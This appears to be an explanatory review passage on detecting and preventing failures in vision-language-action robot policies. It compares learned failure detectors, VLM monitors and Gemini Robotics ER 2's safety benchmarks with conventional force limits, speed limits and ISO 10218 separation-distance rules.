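The table's results are based on the highest failure score at any point in an attempt, so an alarm after a glass has broken counts as much as one before. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only alarms raised by the moment of failure. Its detector, VLA-TuG, also uses the policy's features, but from each failed attempt it trains only on the part before the mistake. The researchers reason that later features show what a failed attempt looks like, not what leads to one.

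The evaluation used 3,180 attempts by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash watched the videos and marked when each failure became apparent, so the timings depend on its judgement. The early-detection score is the average share of failures caught in time as the false-alarm rate varies from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised random alarms at the start of attempts would score 20.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks |
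|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The SAFE column shows results for the more complex version of SAFE. On familiar simulated tasks, VLA-TuG catches most failures in time. On unseen real tasks, where a general-purpose robot most needs a detector, both VLA-TuG and SAFE are barely better than random alarms.

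The score also doesn't measure how much warning the robot gets, because an alarm at the moment of failure counts as early. On LIBERO-X, the detector runs every 0.4 seconds, so a gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres between checks.

Podolinsky and colleagues' method lets the user limit both false alarms and missed failures, and it sets no threshold if it can't support those limits. On LIBERO-X, with false-alarm limits between 15% and 50%, it set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. When it did set one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the runs with a threshold, compared with at most 21% of runs for earlier methods. Part of that advantage comes from setting no threshold in the harder cases.

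Even the 15% limit allows a false alarm in about one of every seven successful attempts. How far an operator can trust an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails:

P(failure | alarm) = f·d / (f·d + (1 − f)·a)

where f is the failure rate, d the share of failures detected and a the false-alarm rate. Suppose d is 70% and a is 10%. If the robot fails in 40% of attempts, 82% of alarms are real. If it fails in only 5%, just 27% are. A better policy therefore needs a better detector, or its operators will learn to ignore the alarms.

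Podolinsky and colleagues also show a few cases in which an alarm paused the robot, a correction moved the gripper towards its target, and the attempt then succeeded. They did not measure how often such corrections work.

### Checking against a prediction or a second model

A world model provides another check by predicting what the cameras should show after the commanded movement. A large difference between the predicted and real images suggests that something has gone wrong. *ReAP* (2026) cites two detectors built on world models, Foresight for long tasks and ContactGuard for the moments before contact.

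Video models tend to predict success, even for actions that will fail. Comparing the prediction with the camera image can still reveal a failure after it happens, for example when the model predicts a lift but the cup is still on the table. It is harder to warn the robot before it acts, because the predicted video may show no sign of the failure. Comparing images can also raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a shadow.

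A second model can monitor the robot and interrupt it. *VoLo* (2026), from Nvidia, uses a vision-language model (VLM) to plan a task, monitor the policy controlling the robot and take over partway through a movement. The combined system did substantially better on long tasks than a policy or VLM alone, but some of the improvement may come from planning and recovery rather than monitoring.

### Shared blind spots

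A detector that uses the policy's features can't recover information the policy has lost. If a fully inserted plug and one that is 2 millimetres out produce the same features, the detector gives them the same failure score. A slipping grip also gets the same score as a firm one if no camera can show the difference.

A failure detector that shares a policy's representation also lacks any information missing from that representation, but it won't necessarily make the same mistakes. A policy can have the right information and fail to use it. For example, when a wine bottle was moved, π0.5's attention followed it but its arm usually didn't. A detector with access to those features could in principle detect the mismatch between the attention and the arm's movement.

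There is only indirect evidence that unfamiliar tasks make a policy and its failure detector fail together. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, one detector that measures distances between features scored 71.2 on familiar tasks and 15.9 on new skills, which is worse than random alarms. A shared failure would explain the drop, but the detector may instead have overfitted to its training tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one detector the policy's features and another its own camera and touch sensor, then check whether the first misses more of the failures that the policy's features can't reveal.

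The benefit of adding a second detector depends on whether it misses the same failures as the first. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of attempts and each detector misses a fifth of those failures. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss a failure in 2 of every 1,000 attempts. If they miss the same failures, this rises to 10 in 1,000. A separate vision-language model is only partly independent, since it may use the same cameras and have learned from similar web images.

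### Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a second model of this kind. It plans the task, passes each step to a VLA and judges progress from the video. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached in 57.4% of cases. It found the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot pouring 50 millilitres of coffee a second would pour 48 millilitres in that time.

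The safety evidence covers four abilities. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the first three.

- **Refusing unsafe calls:** whether the model declines to carry out an unsafe action through the VLA.
- **Judging feasibility:** whether it can predict that a task is impossible for the robot.
- **Asking for help:** whether it requests human intervention when it is uncertain.
- **Stopping for people:** whether it detects someone nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop.

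Parada's announcement and Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), give no success rates for the first three. Both refer to a separate safety technical report. On the fourth, Hansen and Xu say ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. They also report that it beat its predecessor and other leading models at detecting people and following safety instructions. Whether a model is safe enough depends on how often it fails to stop and how long it takes to stop, which a ranking against other models doesn't show.

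According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, leading models from 2025 broke physical safety constraints at least 30% of the time in an earlier ASIMOV test. *ARC* also argues that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but can't certify a whole robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site.

Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2 bars its use in safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. For the previous generation, the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

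### Force limits, speed limits and emergency stops

Conventional safeguards work without any information about the robot's task. A force limit stops the arm when it pushes too hard, a speed limit caps how fast it can move, and an emergency stop overrides the policy. Engineers can test each one separately and calculate how often its parts will fail.

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its February 2025 revision absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, according to the newsletter essay *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*. The standard requires a risk assessment, protective and emergency stops, and safety functions of proven reliability. A robot that shares space with people must either keep far enough away to stop in time or limit the force of any contact.

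A simplified version of the distance calculation shows why a learned detector is hard to use here:

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b

The distance a robot must keep from a person depends on how quickly its system reacts. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop once it starts braking. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the robot needs 0.89 metres of separation. If the system takes 1 second, the robot needs 3.23 metres. The calculation needs a reaction time the system can guarantee, not an average from a benchmark.

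These rules apply whatever generates the movement, so a robot with a VLA can meet them if separate hardware does the stopping. They don't set a success rate for the policy or require a test of whether it recognises hazards. A robot can stay within its force limit while pouring hot coffee on a keyboard or handing someone a knife blade-first. A risk assessment also starts from the robot's intended tasks, which are hard to list for a machine that accepts any spoken instruction. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* adds that adapting a model to a new body within hours, which developers present as an advantage, makes the model harder to deploy under liability.

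Learned and conventional safeguards cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends using both, with a reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense and separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. The last resort, an emergency stop, can itself be dangerous on a humanoid, because a robot that has to balance may fall on someone if its power is cut.
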